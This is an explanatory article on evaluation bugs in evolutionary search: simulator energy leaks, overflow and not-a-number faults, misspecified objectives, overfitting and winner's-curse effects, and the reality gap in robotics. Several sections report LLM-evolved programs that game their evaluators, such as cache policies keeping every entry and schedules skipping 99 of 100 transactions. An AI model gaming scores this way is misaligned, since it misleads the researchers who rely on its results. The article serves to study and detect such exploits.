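# Evaluation bugs mistaken for progress in evolutionary computation: how they arise, how they are found and how they are corrected

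## How evolutionary search is scored and why it finds errors in the scoring

In evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science, a program generates many possible solutions to a problem, scores them, keeps the better ones and makes altered copies of those. It then scores the copies and repeats the process. Researchers have used this method to design robot bodies and optical lenses, to repair faulty software and, in the last few years, to look for new algorithms, with language models writing the code.

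A researcher can use evolutionary search without knowing what a good solution looks like or why it works, as long as a program can score better solutions above worse ones. But those scores are all that guides the search. If an error in the scoring program gives high marks to a useless solution, the search breeds from that solution, and the researcher sees the score climb much as it would during real progress. Researchers have run into such errors since at least the 1990s, when the solutions being tested were simulated animals made of blocks, and they were still finding them in 2026.

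### The loop and the evaluator

An evolutionary search works on a population of candidate solutions, such as robot bodies, the controllers that move them, software patches, whole programs or prompts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from practitioners, describes the search as a loop of replication, variation and selection. Replication copies a data structure in the computer's memory. Variation changes parts of the copy at random or mixes parts of two parents. Selection relies on a fitness function, the rule that scores each candidate; for a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. Karl Sims, who evolved the block animals, typically kept a population of 300, let the best fifth survive each generation and replaced the rest with the survivors' offspring. In newer systems,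 a language model varies candidates by editing high-scoring programs.

The fitness function may be a single line of code. The evaluator, meaning all the code that produces the score, is usually much longer, and an error in any part of it can change which candidates reproduce. A physics simulator can create energy out of nothing when its time steps are too large. Test cases check only the properties that a programmer thought to include. A timer may count only processor time and miss the time a program spends idle. A numerical tolerance of, say, a millionth, meant to allow for rounding errors, also passes answers that are wrong by that amount. If the expected answers are in a file that a candidate can overwrite, the candidate can change what counts as correct.

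### Four things that look like progress

An evaluation bug is an error in the evaluator that makes the score differ from what its designers meant it to compute. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes an example. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has already read, and an eviction policy decides which entries to discard to save memory. In a search for better policies, two of four runs reached a score of 95.6, the same as the model scores with its cache intact. The researchers checked the two programs and found that they kept every entry. Both used a library function that reorders the full list of entries so that the best ones are at the end, but lacked the code that then keeps only that end. The evaluator never compared the length of the list with the memory budget. The researchers added this check, corrected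 both programs and ran them again. Candidates like these, which score well because of a flaw in the evaluation and not because they do the task, are exploits.

A misspecified objective fails to capture the task even when the code works as intended. Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored each by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would use limbs or move somewhat like snakes. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to carry the speed further. Falling turned the potential energy of their tall bodies into speed. The physics was correct in this case, although his swimming and jumping creatures did exploit errors in the simulator. The speed measurement was also correct, but the score did not require creatures to move by their own effort. To stop creatures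 from gaining speed by falling, Sims first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum, and only then scored its movement.

Such a repair can uncover another gap of the same kind. Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and scores went up nearly tenfold for some very tall creatures. When he watched them, he saw that they were made of a few heavy blocks on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole, which was the block that had started lowest, into the air.

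Overfitting to the tests differs from both because the candidate really does perform well on the cases that produce its score, but it performs badly on others. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models improve kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, and scored the kernels on a fixed set of configurations. In one cryptographic task, every scored configuration had a certain parameter equal to 2. The winning kernel checked for that value and ran faster code when it found it, which raised its score to 8.14 times the starting program's. On a configuration with the parameter equal to 3, it reached only 0.90 times the starting program's performance. Testing a candidate on cases or conditions that selection never used is called held-out evaluation. Across 22 tasks, 16 of 53 apparent wins (30 percent) failed it.

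The remaining possibility is that a candidate scores well by luck. Many evaluators use random starting positions or random test data, and the best of many noisy scores is on average too high, because selection favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a standard evolutionary method to tune the rewards of a learning agent. The best candidate scored 0.707 on three random seeds per task and 0.587 on ten fresh ones, and Metoyer offers selection on noise as an exploratory explanation for the drop. The excess shrinks with more measurement. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found it to be 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items and 1 to 5 points with 256.

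Whether a missing check is a bug or a misspecified objective depends on what the researchers meant to measure, which they seldom write down in full. The cache evaluator's omission of memory was a bug because the researchers meant to compare policies at a fixed budget. If they had meant to measure accuracy alone, the evaluator would have been correct. Lehman and colleagues list the two kinds of error separately in their collection, as misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging. The distinction matters in practice because each kind of problem needs a different remedy. Ten more random seeds would have given Sims a more precise measure of how fast his creatures fell, but would not have corrected the objective that rewarded falling. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which reports on work with AlphaEvolve, a program-evolving system from Google DeepMind, also treats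 noisy evaluation and unintended exploits as separate problems. It uses averaging over several seeds to address only the noise.

### Why a search finds rare errors

A bug that ordinary testing would almost never reveal can be nearly certain to turn up in a search. Suppose that each new candidate has the same small probability p of being an exploit, independently of the others. All N candidates miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one hits it with probability

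1 − (1 − p)^N.

If one candidate in ten thousand triggers the bug (p = 0.0001), a programmer who tries a hundred candidates by hand has about a 1 percent chance of triggering it. A search that evaluates 10,000 candidates has a 63 percent chance, and one that evaluates 50,000 has a 99.3 percent chance.

In a real search, p is unknown and changes over time. Offspring resemble their parents, so if half of an exploit already earns a few extra points, selection moves the population towards the full exploit and p rises. p can also fall to almost zero if the population settles on a design that no single change can turn into one that exploits the bug. The formula gives an order of magnitude for blind discovery, and a real search may find the bug faster or more slowly.

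In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search methods, all using the same language model, on the task of ordering 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The score is 1,000,000 divided by one plus the total running time. The best complete schedules took 227 time units, for a score of 4,386. One method, run 40 times for 200 steps each, produced a program that took 46 units and scored 21,277, about four times any earlier result. The program scheduled one transaction in each workload and skipped the other 99. The evaluator checked the returned list for repeats and invalid entries but did not check that it included every transaction.

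Only two of the 40 runs ended with this exploit. A single run would have had a 5 percent chance of finding it, and three runs would have had about a 15 percent chance. Oved and colleagues point out that papers in this field usually report one run and at most three, so several studies could use the same faulty evaluator without anyone noticing. Whoever searched most would be most likely to trigger the fault, and it would look like the best result so far. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes the general point that the more candidates a search ranks, the more likely it is that the evaluator has overstated the quality of the top one.

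### Why an exploit spreads

A single exploit is enough to spoil a result if the researcher reports the best score. Selection makes this worse by filling the population with copies of the exploit. Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* works out how quickly this happens for several common ways of choosing parents. The simplest to follow is the tournament of two, which draws two individuals at random, copies the better one into the next generation, and repeats until that generation is full.

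Suppose the exploit beats everything else. An ordinary candidate then wins a place only when both individuals drawn are ordinary. If ordinary candidates make up a share q of the population, their expected share in the next generation is q², in the one after that q⁴, and after t generations q^(2^t). One exploit in a population of 1,000 means a starting share of 0.999, so the ordinary share after t generations is

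0.999^(2^t).

The exploit is rare at first. It makes up about 3 percent of the population after five generations, about 23 percent after eight, 64 percent after ten and 98 percent after twelve. At the thirteenth generation, the expected number of ordinary candidates drops below one. Goldberg and Deb's approximation for the takeover time, log₂ n + log₂(ln n) for a population of n, gives 12.8 generations for n = 1,000. Making the population ten times as large delays takeover by fewer than four generations.

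The calculation assumes that selection acts alone, with no further mutation or mixing, that scores stay fixed and that the exploit always wins. Each assumption can fail. Mutation breaks some copies of the exploit, but a tournament of two nearly doubles the number of copies of a rare winner each generation, so the exploit still spreads if fewer than about half of its copies break. With purely random draws, a single copy dies out before it has spread in roughly one case in five. Many searches prevent this by always keeping their best candidate. The speed of spread also depends on the selection method. If candidates produce offspring in proportion to their scores, an exploit with four times the score of everything else fills a population of 1,000 in about ten generations, but one with a 10 percent advantage takes about 145.

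Real populations fill up less neatly, but they show the same effect. In a companion study of the same scheduling task, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs were all the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. Gallego's search kept only the best program and replaced it whenever a new one scored higher, so an exploit could take over in a single round. Once an exploit takes over, the search produces variations of a worthless program. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, therefore have a separate language-model agent read each candidate that passes evaluation, and they bar the ones it flags from becoming parents.

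### Why a rising score cannot settle the matter

Researchers usually illustrate a successful run by plotting the best score so far, which by definition never falls. Each rise in the curve means that the evaluator returned a higher score than before, whether because of an improvement or an exploit. Reading the curve as progress therefore requires assuming that the evaluator is sound, even though that is in doubt.

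In three runs that Gallego studied, the search score gave no sign of when it stopped tracking performance on a held-out configuration. He measured both afterwards for every program that had been the current best. They rose together until a program appeared that was tailored to the scored configurations. After that, the search score kept rising, while held-out performance fell below that of the starting program or the output became wrong.

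A sudden jump in the score is a reason to look for an exploit, but real discoveries also cause jumps, and an exploit can raise the score gradually. A slightly taller creature falls slightly faster, so Sims's score could have climbed smoothly all the way. Telling an exploit from a discovery therefore takes evidence other than the score, which can come from watching the creature move, reading the program, or testing it on something new. The AlphaEvolve users who wrote about probes gathered such evidence routinely. They made a small run first, compared its held-out results with the optimised score, and worked out why the held-out results lagged behind before starting a larger run.

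Held-out results can also be misread. Two of Gallego's 16 failures were harmless, because the held-out configuration already ran close to the hardware's limit and left no room for a gain to show. Wrongly trusting a pass is more serious. Fresh test data expose luck and overfitting, but they don't expose an evaluation bug if the same faulty code processes them. On the scheduling task, Oved and colleagues rescored the best program from every run to remove the luck of a single random workload, and the schedule with one transaction still came first.

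## Errors in physics simulators, 1994 to 2013

Testing an evolved creature from a new starting position won't reveal that the simulator creates energy whenever a limb moves quickly, because the same error will occur there. Researchers who evolved creatures and controllers in simulated worlds in the 1990s and 2000s found such faults mostly by looking at what had evolved.

A physics simulator divides time into short steps. At each step it calculates the forces on every body, uses them to update the velocities, and uses the velocities to update the positions. It must also detect when bodies collide and push them apart. These calculations are approximate, and programmers check them on the kinds of movement they expect, but an evolutionary search can produce other kinds.

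### Swimmers that gained energy by twitching

Karl Sims evolved swimmers as well as walkers. He switched gravity off, simulated water resistance on every moving surface, and scored each creature by how fast its centre of mass moved away from the starting point. Some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. Lehman and colleagues explain that the simulator at that stage used Euler's method, the simplest way of calculating motion step by step. It worked well for typical motion, but in fast motion its errors accumulated and gave the creatures free energy.

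A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity and w its angular frequency in radians per second, so that its acceleration is −w²x. Euler's method assumes that the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step last for the whole step. For a step of length h it therefore computes

x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hw²x.

Without friction, the energy per unit of mass, E = ½(v² + w²x²), should stay constant. Putting the new values into this expression gives

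E_new = ½[(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)²] = E(1 + (hw)²).

When the squares are multiplied out, the terms −2hw²xv and +2hw²xv cancel, and the remaining error is always positive. Euler's method therefore adds energy at every step, whatever the weight's position and direction of motion. In a plot of v against wx, the true motion is a circle. Each Euler step follows the tangent, so it ends outside the circle.

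With a step of 0.01 seconds, 1,000 steps cover ten seconds. At w = 1, where one swing takes about six seconds, the energy grows by a factor of 1.0001^1000, or about 1.1. At w = 10, it grows by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. The table gives the energy after ten seconds, as a multiple of the starting energy, for smaller steps and for two better methods.

| Method | Step (seconds) | Slow swing, w = 1 | Fast swing, w = 10 |
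|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 0.01 | 1.11 | about 21,000 |
| Euler | 0.001 | 1.01 | 2.72 |
| Euler | 0.0001 | 1.001 | 1.11 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.01 | within 0.5% of 1 | within about 5% of 1 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 0.01 | 1.00000 | 0.99999 |

Over a fixed time T, the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(w²hT), so a motion ten times as fast needs a step a hundred times as short to be equally accurate. Changing the method takes much less computation than shortening the step. Semi-implicit Euler differs from Euler's method only in updating the velocity first and then using the new velocity to update the position. The energy then wobbles a little but does not build up as long as hw stays below 2. Fourth-order Runge–Kutta evaluates the forces four times within each step and combines the results. In this example it loses about one part in 70,000 of the energy. The figures in the table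 are for a weight released from rest.

The calculation may also explain why the creatures twitched small parts. On the same spring, a part with a hundredth of the mass swings ten times as fast. This is the difference between the last two columns of the table. Sims had also made muscle strength proportional to a part's cross-section, while mass grew with volume, so small parts were strong for their weight.

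Water resistance ought to have damped such movements. Suppose that drag slows the weight at a rate c, adding −cv to its acceleration. Euler's method then multiplies the energy, on average over a swing, by

1 − hc + (hw)²

at each step. The weight gains energy whenever hw² is greater than c. With h = 0.01 and drag strong enough to take away 63 percent of a coasting body's speed in a second (c = 1), any swing faster than w = 10 gains more from the error than it loses to the water. An evolved creature has motors and many joints, so the formula does not predict its speed, but it shows how twitching could pay even in a simulation with drag.

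By the time Sims described his simulator in print in 1994, he had replaced Euler's method with a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which estimates its error at each step and adjusts the step length accordingly. He warned other researchers that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding. With the faults repaired, he evolved swimmers that paddled with flippers and others with long, jointed bodies that swam like snakes.

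### Collisions with limbs, walls and the ground

Sims's jumpers exploited a different error. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. A real creature cannot lift itself this way, because the forces between its parts cancel out. In other runs, creatures evolved paddles and travelled by hitting their own bodies with them, which worked because the simulator did not conserve momentum properly.

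Both exploits are much easier to see in a video than in a list of scores. Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a video of "bloopers", with outtakes of creatures that had found unexpected ways to cheat. To handle collisions, the 1994 simulator shortened a step if two parts would otherwise overlap too far, and it used sudden impulses for fast impacts and spring forces for slow ones. Sims also gave a score of zero to any creature whose parts still overlapped after a short simulation meant to push them apart.

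A similar fault appeared in NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve while the game is running. In one exercise, players place walls so that the robots learn to go round them. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls and over the top. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine that NERO used. The developers closed the loophole, and the robots then learned to walk round the walls. The bug had presumably caused little trouble in other games, because ordinary players have little reason to try thousands of different movements against a wall.

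Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short a time step each robot needed. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps than robots with few cells.

Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which led to a long time step. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected the overlap with an upward force, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

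In a simple model of contact, a cell moving downwards at speed v can travel up to vh below the surface before the next check, where h is the time step. If the simulator treats an overlap of depth d as a compressed spring of stiffness k, the spring stores energy ½kd². In a real collision, that energy comes from the cell's motion as the ground slows it down. Here the cell has met no resistance on the way in, so the simulator adds up to ½k(vh)² of energy to the system. A step ten times as long can add a hundred times as much.

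Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, changed the calculation of the time step to reduce ground penetration, and increased the damping on contact with the ground. The minimum size excluded the small bodies that had exposed the fault, while the other two changes addressed the physics. Sims's creatures had to move in a way that the integration handled badly, whereas in Cheney's simulator a robot's body also determined how accurately it was scored, so selection could favour bodies that made the scoring less accurate.

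### Carbon atoms in one place

William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the hollow ball known as a buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary search scored each arrangement by the energy the model calculated. The search soon found arrangements with very low energy, in which all the atoms sat at the same point in space.

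The physicists asked why the genetic algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists changed the model to forbid superposition, and the team ran the search again. The new search also produced very low energies, this time by breaking another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

A model can pass many tests and still fail like this, because people test it on arrangements that occur in nature. The Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance r, is an example:

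U(r) = A·e^(−Br) − C/r⁶.

The first term represents short-range repulsion and the second represents attraction, and A, B and C are positive constants fitted to measurements. The formula works well at ordinary distances. But as r shrinks to zero, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. People who model real crystals start with the atoms apart, so they may never notice this flaw, but a search for the lowest energy will move the atoms towards r = 0. Punch's model may have failed for some other reason, but any model with this flaw would have given the same result.

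This case fits better among the evaluation bugs than among the misspecified fitness functions, where Lehman and colleagues list it. The physicists wanted the energy of a real arrangement of atoms, but the model returned an energy that no real arrangement has.

### An aircraft that stopped without a force

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was evolving programs to stop aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks on to a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the pressure of the brakes on the drums. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), aircraft weighing 4 to 25 tonnes and arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second had to stop within 335 metres. The force on the cable could not exceed 360 kilonewtons, the pilot could not experience more than 2.8 g, and the force on the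 hook had to stay within the limit of the aircraft's structure. A simulator ran each landing and gave the program penalty points for its failures, so a perfect program scored zero.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced nearly perfect programs, even with heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

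Accounts of the fault differ. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs created forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator took the force to be zero. A single byte, for example, can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 256 rolls over to 0 and 260 becomes 4. Suppose that the limit on a force is 200 and the simulator stores forces in a byte. A program that applies a force of 210 fails, but one that applies 260 passes because the simulator stores 260 as 4. As a search tries stronger braking, the score first gets worse and then, past 255, becomes excellent.

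Feldt gave a different account five years after the experiment, in his thesis *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002). He wrote that the programs returned "not-a-number", a value that computers use for the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. When a program did this at a particular point in the landing, the simulator recorded success even though the program had expended no energy.

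The 2002 version is probably more accurate, because it was written much closer to the event and fits how the software handled numbers. Feldt's simulator was written in Java, and the programs computed with floating-point numbers, which do not roll over to zero in Java when they grow too large. They become "infinity" instead, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives not-a-number, an undefined value. The two versions may therefore describe stages of one fault that began with enormous forces and ended with an undefined value. Not-a-number can also pass a safety check, because any test of whether it is larger than another number returns false. If a simulator adds a penalty only when the force is larger than 360 kilonewtons, it adds none for an undefined force.

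All the programs in the population soon used the exploit. Feldt traced one simulated landing step by step and, by his account, spotted the fault easily. He corrected it, reviewed the rest of the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

The published results come from the repaired simulator and show that the task was hard. Feldt ran the search 80 times, each with 1,000 programs over 200 generations and 25 test landings per program, or about five million simulated landings per run. He then tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. These programs failed 13 percent of the landings on average, ranging from 392 failures for the best to 3,609 for the worst. In the 1998 paper, Feldt called the evaluation environment a "single point of failure" because an error there affects every program the search develops.

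Feldt also remarked in 2002 that other researchers had similar experiences but that few reported them in their final papers. He quoted the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who had written that such bugs "are never reported in any publication". Bentley exaggerated, since Sims had published a warning in 1994, but the known cases do not show how common these faults were.

### Ways to check a simulator

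In most of these cases, people found the fault by watching or inspecting what the search had produced. This works when the exploit looks absurd, as with a robot walking up a wall, but less well when the error is small. For example, people may not notice anything wrong with a swimmer that gets a tenth of its energy from the integration method, because it may look like one that swims well.

Feldt was suspicious of a success because it came early. A researcher can notice this without a picture, but only with a fair idea of how difficult the problem is. Later results supported Feldt's suspicion. A researcher working on a new kind of problem may not know how soon to expect success, and an exploit that takes a hundred generations to appear will not seem suspiciously early.

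Researchers can test for errors that depend on the time step by running the best candidate again with a step half or a tenth as long. Real movement should change little. In the spring example, cutting the step from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds reduces the energy of the fast swing from 21,000 times the starting value to 2.7 times, which exposes the error. A robot that moves by sinking into the ground should also slow down. When creatures bounce and stumble, a tiny difference in one footfall can change every later one, so researchers should compare average speed over several runs rather than the exact path. The test does not detect faults unrelated to the time step, such as the hole in the carbon model.

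An energy check can catch more kinds of error. At any moment, a creature's energy should equal what it started with, plus the work its muscles have done, minus what friction and drag have removed. The simulator can track these quantities as it runs and reject a candidate if its energy differs from the expected total by more than a set tolerance. This would catch the twitching swimmers, and the vibrating robots too if the total includes the energy stored in contact with the ground.

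For Feldt's aircraft, the most energetic landing in the requirements had 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. To remove that energy within 335 metres, the brakes must apply an average force of at least 88.1 million ÷ 335, or about 263 kilonewtons. A program that stops such an aircraft with almost no force must be wrong, even if it scores well.

Conservation of momentum provides another test. If a creature starts at rest in empty space, without gravity, water or ground, its centre of mass should stay still however its body moves. If the centre of mass drifts, the simulator is applying a force that has no physical source, as Sims's collision code did when two corners met.

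Other faults can be prevented by limiting what the evaluator accepts. Feldt's simulator could have rejected any program that returned an undefined or infinite number, and Punch's physicists could have set a minimum distance between atoms from the start. But someone has to think of each limit, and the second run of the carbon search shows how easily the next one can be missed. Running the evolved controller on a physical robot avoids the need to anticipate each limit but creates other difficulties.

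### Using evolution to find software faults

Sims called evolution a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, but doubted that it was the most practical. Feldt took the idea more seriously, reasoning that if a search could find a fault in a simulator without being designed to test it, researchers could deliberately use search to test other software.

Feldt began with the requirements. For *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), he analysed where 400 evolved brake programs failed. None broke the limit on cable force, which suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. Many failures of the hook-force limit clustered just below certain combinations of mass and speed. The official requirements gave the limit only at those points, and Feldt proposed asking the client whether a continuous rule would be wiser. He cautioned that evolved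 programs may struggle with landings that a human programmer's code would handle, in which case the failures reflect the search method more than the problem.

The 2002 thesis later describes a search that evolves the tests themselves. Each candidate is an input for the program under test, and it scores well if it triggers a failure or behaviour the developer has not seen before. The researcher therefore wants the search to find behaviour that would have been an exploit in the brake experiment. For instance, if a program's output must never exceed 100, an input that produces 97 can score higher than one that produces 40, and the search breeds new inputs from it.

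Feldt's prototype, WiseR, assembled tests from small building blocks, rewarded those that showed something new, and asked the developer whether the behaviour was right. In a trial on a short routine that should return the largest item in a list, WiseR produced a list of two numbers with the larger one second. The routine gave the wrong answer because it never checked the last item. Other tests mixed numbers with text and crashed the routine, a case the developer had not considered. The trial covered only this routine, and Feldt did not compare WiseR with random testing, arguing that a fair comparison was hard to define when the developer's choices steer the search. The trial therefore shows that such a search can find faults, but not that it finds more than random inputs would.

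Lehman and colleagues write that Feldt's experiment led to ideas that others later recognised as important early work in search-based software engineering, which applies search methods to building and testing software. Others had tested software this way before him. His own review of the field describes a 1996 study in which Jones, Sthamer and Eyres used a genetic algorithm to find inputs that would exercise every branch of a program, a year before the brake programs exploited an error in his simulator. It also covers work by Tracey and colleagues, who searched for inputs that made a safety-critical system raise errors. Most of the earlier work aimed to run every part of the code, whereas Feldt's system looked for surprising behaviour and left a person to decide whether it was a fault, as Feldt had done when he traced the landing.

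He later helped bring the interactive approach to industry. In *An Initial Industrial Evaluation of Interactive Search-Based Testing for Embedded Software*, Marculescu, Feldt and colleagues (2014) wrote that search-based testing could generate large numbers of tests at little cost, but cautioned that the techniques are complex and do not immediately give most companies a usable process.

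## Testing evolved controllers under noise and on real hardware

A simulator can be free of bugs and still mislead an evolutionary search. Every simulator leaves some things out, such as slack in a gear or dust on a sensor, and approximates the rest. A controller that depends on one of these simplifications scores well in simulation and does worse on the robot. Researchers in evolutionary robotics call this loss of performance the reality gap. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones.

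Evolving controllers on the robot itself avoids the problem but takes a long time. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which evolving collision avoidance on a small robot for 100 generations took 65 hours. Robots also break down, and someone has to keep them charged and return them to the start.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, uses the term for the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and calls the resulting loss the performance gap. For a controller π, the performance gap is

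G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the expected score. Keeping the two apart is useful, because a simulator can be wrong about many things without harming a controller that never depends on them. The survey accordingly treats an exact copy of the real world as neither achievable nor necessary.

Making the simulated physics more accurate does not fix a misspecified objective. For example, a score might give a simulated robot full marks for inserting a part to the right depth even if the part would not hold in a real fixture. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this an objective gap and recommends redefining success and comparing the simulator's scores with physical outcomes.

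### Too little noise and too much

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested how much random variation a simulator should include. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, fitted a mathematical model to the measurements, and recorded how much the real readings varied.

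They then evolved neural networks for two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a small arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to reach a desk lamp. For each task they made 15 runs, five with no noise, five with the noise they had measured and five with double that amount. In each run they scored 1,000 candidates on two trials of 20 simulated seconds. They then ran the evolved networks on the real robot and gave each network two marks out of ten, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely its behaviour on the real robot matched the simulation.

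| Task | Noise in the simulator | Average quality in simulation | Average match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Controllers evolved with the measured noise level did best on average in both tasks, but the averages are weak evidence. Each comes from five controllers, the marks were subjective, and the ranges overlap. In light seeking, the match marks ran from 6 to 10 with measured noise and from 4 to 8 with none. Two individual failures are more informative because Jakobi and colleagues could work out what caused them.

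One controller evolved without noise turned through exactly 90 degrees at each wall and circled the arena indefinitely. The real robot never turns through exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this path. The controller's network ignored obstacles on one side, which had not lowered its fitness in simulation, and the robot ran into them.

A light seeker evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. Each of its two sensors drove the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were barely lit and read too low to drive both wheels forward together. In simulation, the noise occasionally raised both readings at once, and the robot moved ahead. The real robot mostly jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It got a match mark of 2.

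Such a controller can depend heavily on the noise level. Suppose each sensor reading is 1 unit too low to drive its wheel, and the noise on the two sensors is independent and normally distributed. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, both readings are high enough about once in 1,900 updates. At ten updates a second, the robot gets a push forward about every three minutes. If the standard deviation is 1, this happens about once in 40 updates, or every four seconds.

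Whether sensors share noise matters as well as how much noise there is. Simulators often give each sensor its own independent noise, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that some groups of real sensors vary together. A controller that averages eight sensors with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If the noise in all eight rises and falls together, averaging does not reduce it, and a controller that looked steady in simulation may be erratic on the robot. Controllers transferred better when Meeden modelled the shared variation too.

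### Randomising what the simulator cannot model

By 1997 Jakobi had concluded that a controller can come to rely on noise if the noise is the same in every trial. He proposed changing the simulator itself from one trial to the next. In his method, the researcher models only the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task needs, and varies them between trials by roughly as much as the model might be wrong. The researcher also identifies everything else in the simulation that a controller could use, and varies it so widely between trials that only controllers that ignore it can score well every time. Jakobi called these simulators minimal simulations.

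Jakobi tried the method on a memory task. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on one side, and at a T-junction must turn towards the side where the light was. The walls around a junction are awkward to model, so he simulated only straight corridors. When the robot had gone far enough down one corridor, the program moved it to the middle of another and turned it to face the wall, with open space to its left and right.

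The simulation now had a wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening. Sensors pointing at that stretch of wall returned high values in some trials, low values in others, and random values in others. If a controller turns correctly only when those values are high, and they are high in a third of trials, the chance that it turns correctly in all ten trials of one evaluation is (1/3)^10, or about one in 59,000. Jakobi also varied the width and length of the corridors, the starting angle, the response of the sensors, and the wheel speeds, so that a robot set to drive straight might follow a curve.

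The simulator took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. It ran 1,000 generations in about four hours, which would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi put one of the evolved networks on a Khepera and ran 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths. The robot turned the right way every time, even in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, although the simulated corridors had never been narrower than 13 centimetres. Sixty successes in 60 trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5 percent, and all the trials tested a single controller.

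Jakobi's other test used a camera that hangs from an overhead frame and moves like a small wheeled robot. Its task was to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. His colleagues had previously evolved controllers for this task on the physical machine in about 36 hours. Those controllers were about 80 percent reliable in suitable light, failed if someone opened the blinds during the day, and failed completely under a set of flashing lamps.

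Jakobi left the lamps out of his simulator, which specified only that a camera pixel returned a brightness between 0 and 13 when pointed at a dark wall and between 14 and 15 when pointed at a white shape. The way the simulator generated values within those ranges changed from trial to trial. Under the flashing lamps, one evolved network reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right, and in 97 of 100 with it on the left.

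The simulator may not explain all of this improvement. Jakobi had also changed the type of neural network, because the earlier type never evolved into a reliable controller in his simulation. That failure suggests a drawback of the method, since the search may find nothing that works if there is too much variation. The researcher must also identify every feature that a controller might wrongly use, and these can be hard to spot.

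Comparing simulations with real robots can reveal some of what the researcher missed. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes a search through thousands of controllers for groups of small robots. The search needed a simulator simple enough to run fast. The researchers built measurements of the real robots into the simulator, then ran experiments in simulation and on eight robots, changing the simulator or the robots where necessary.

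### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

The transferability approach includes physical trials in the search itself. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) describe it as making the search account for the limits of the simulation. The search evolves controllers in the simulator, but the researchers occasionally run one on the robot and measure how much its real behaviour differs from its simulated behaviour. A regression model trained on these few measurements predicts the difference for controllers that have never run on the robot, using a short description of each one's simulated behaviour.

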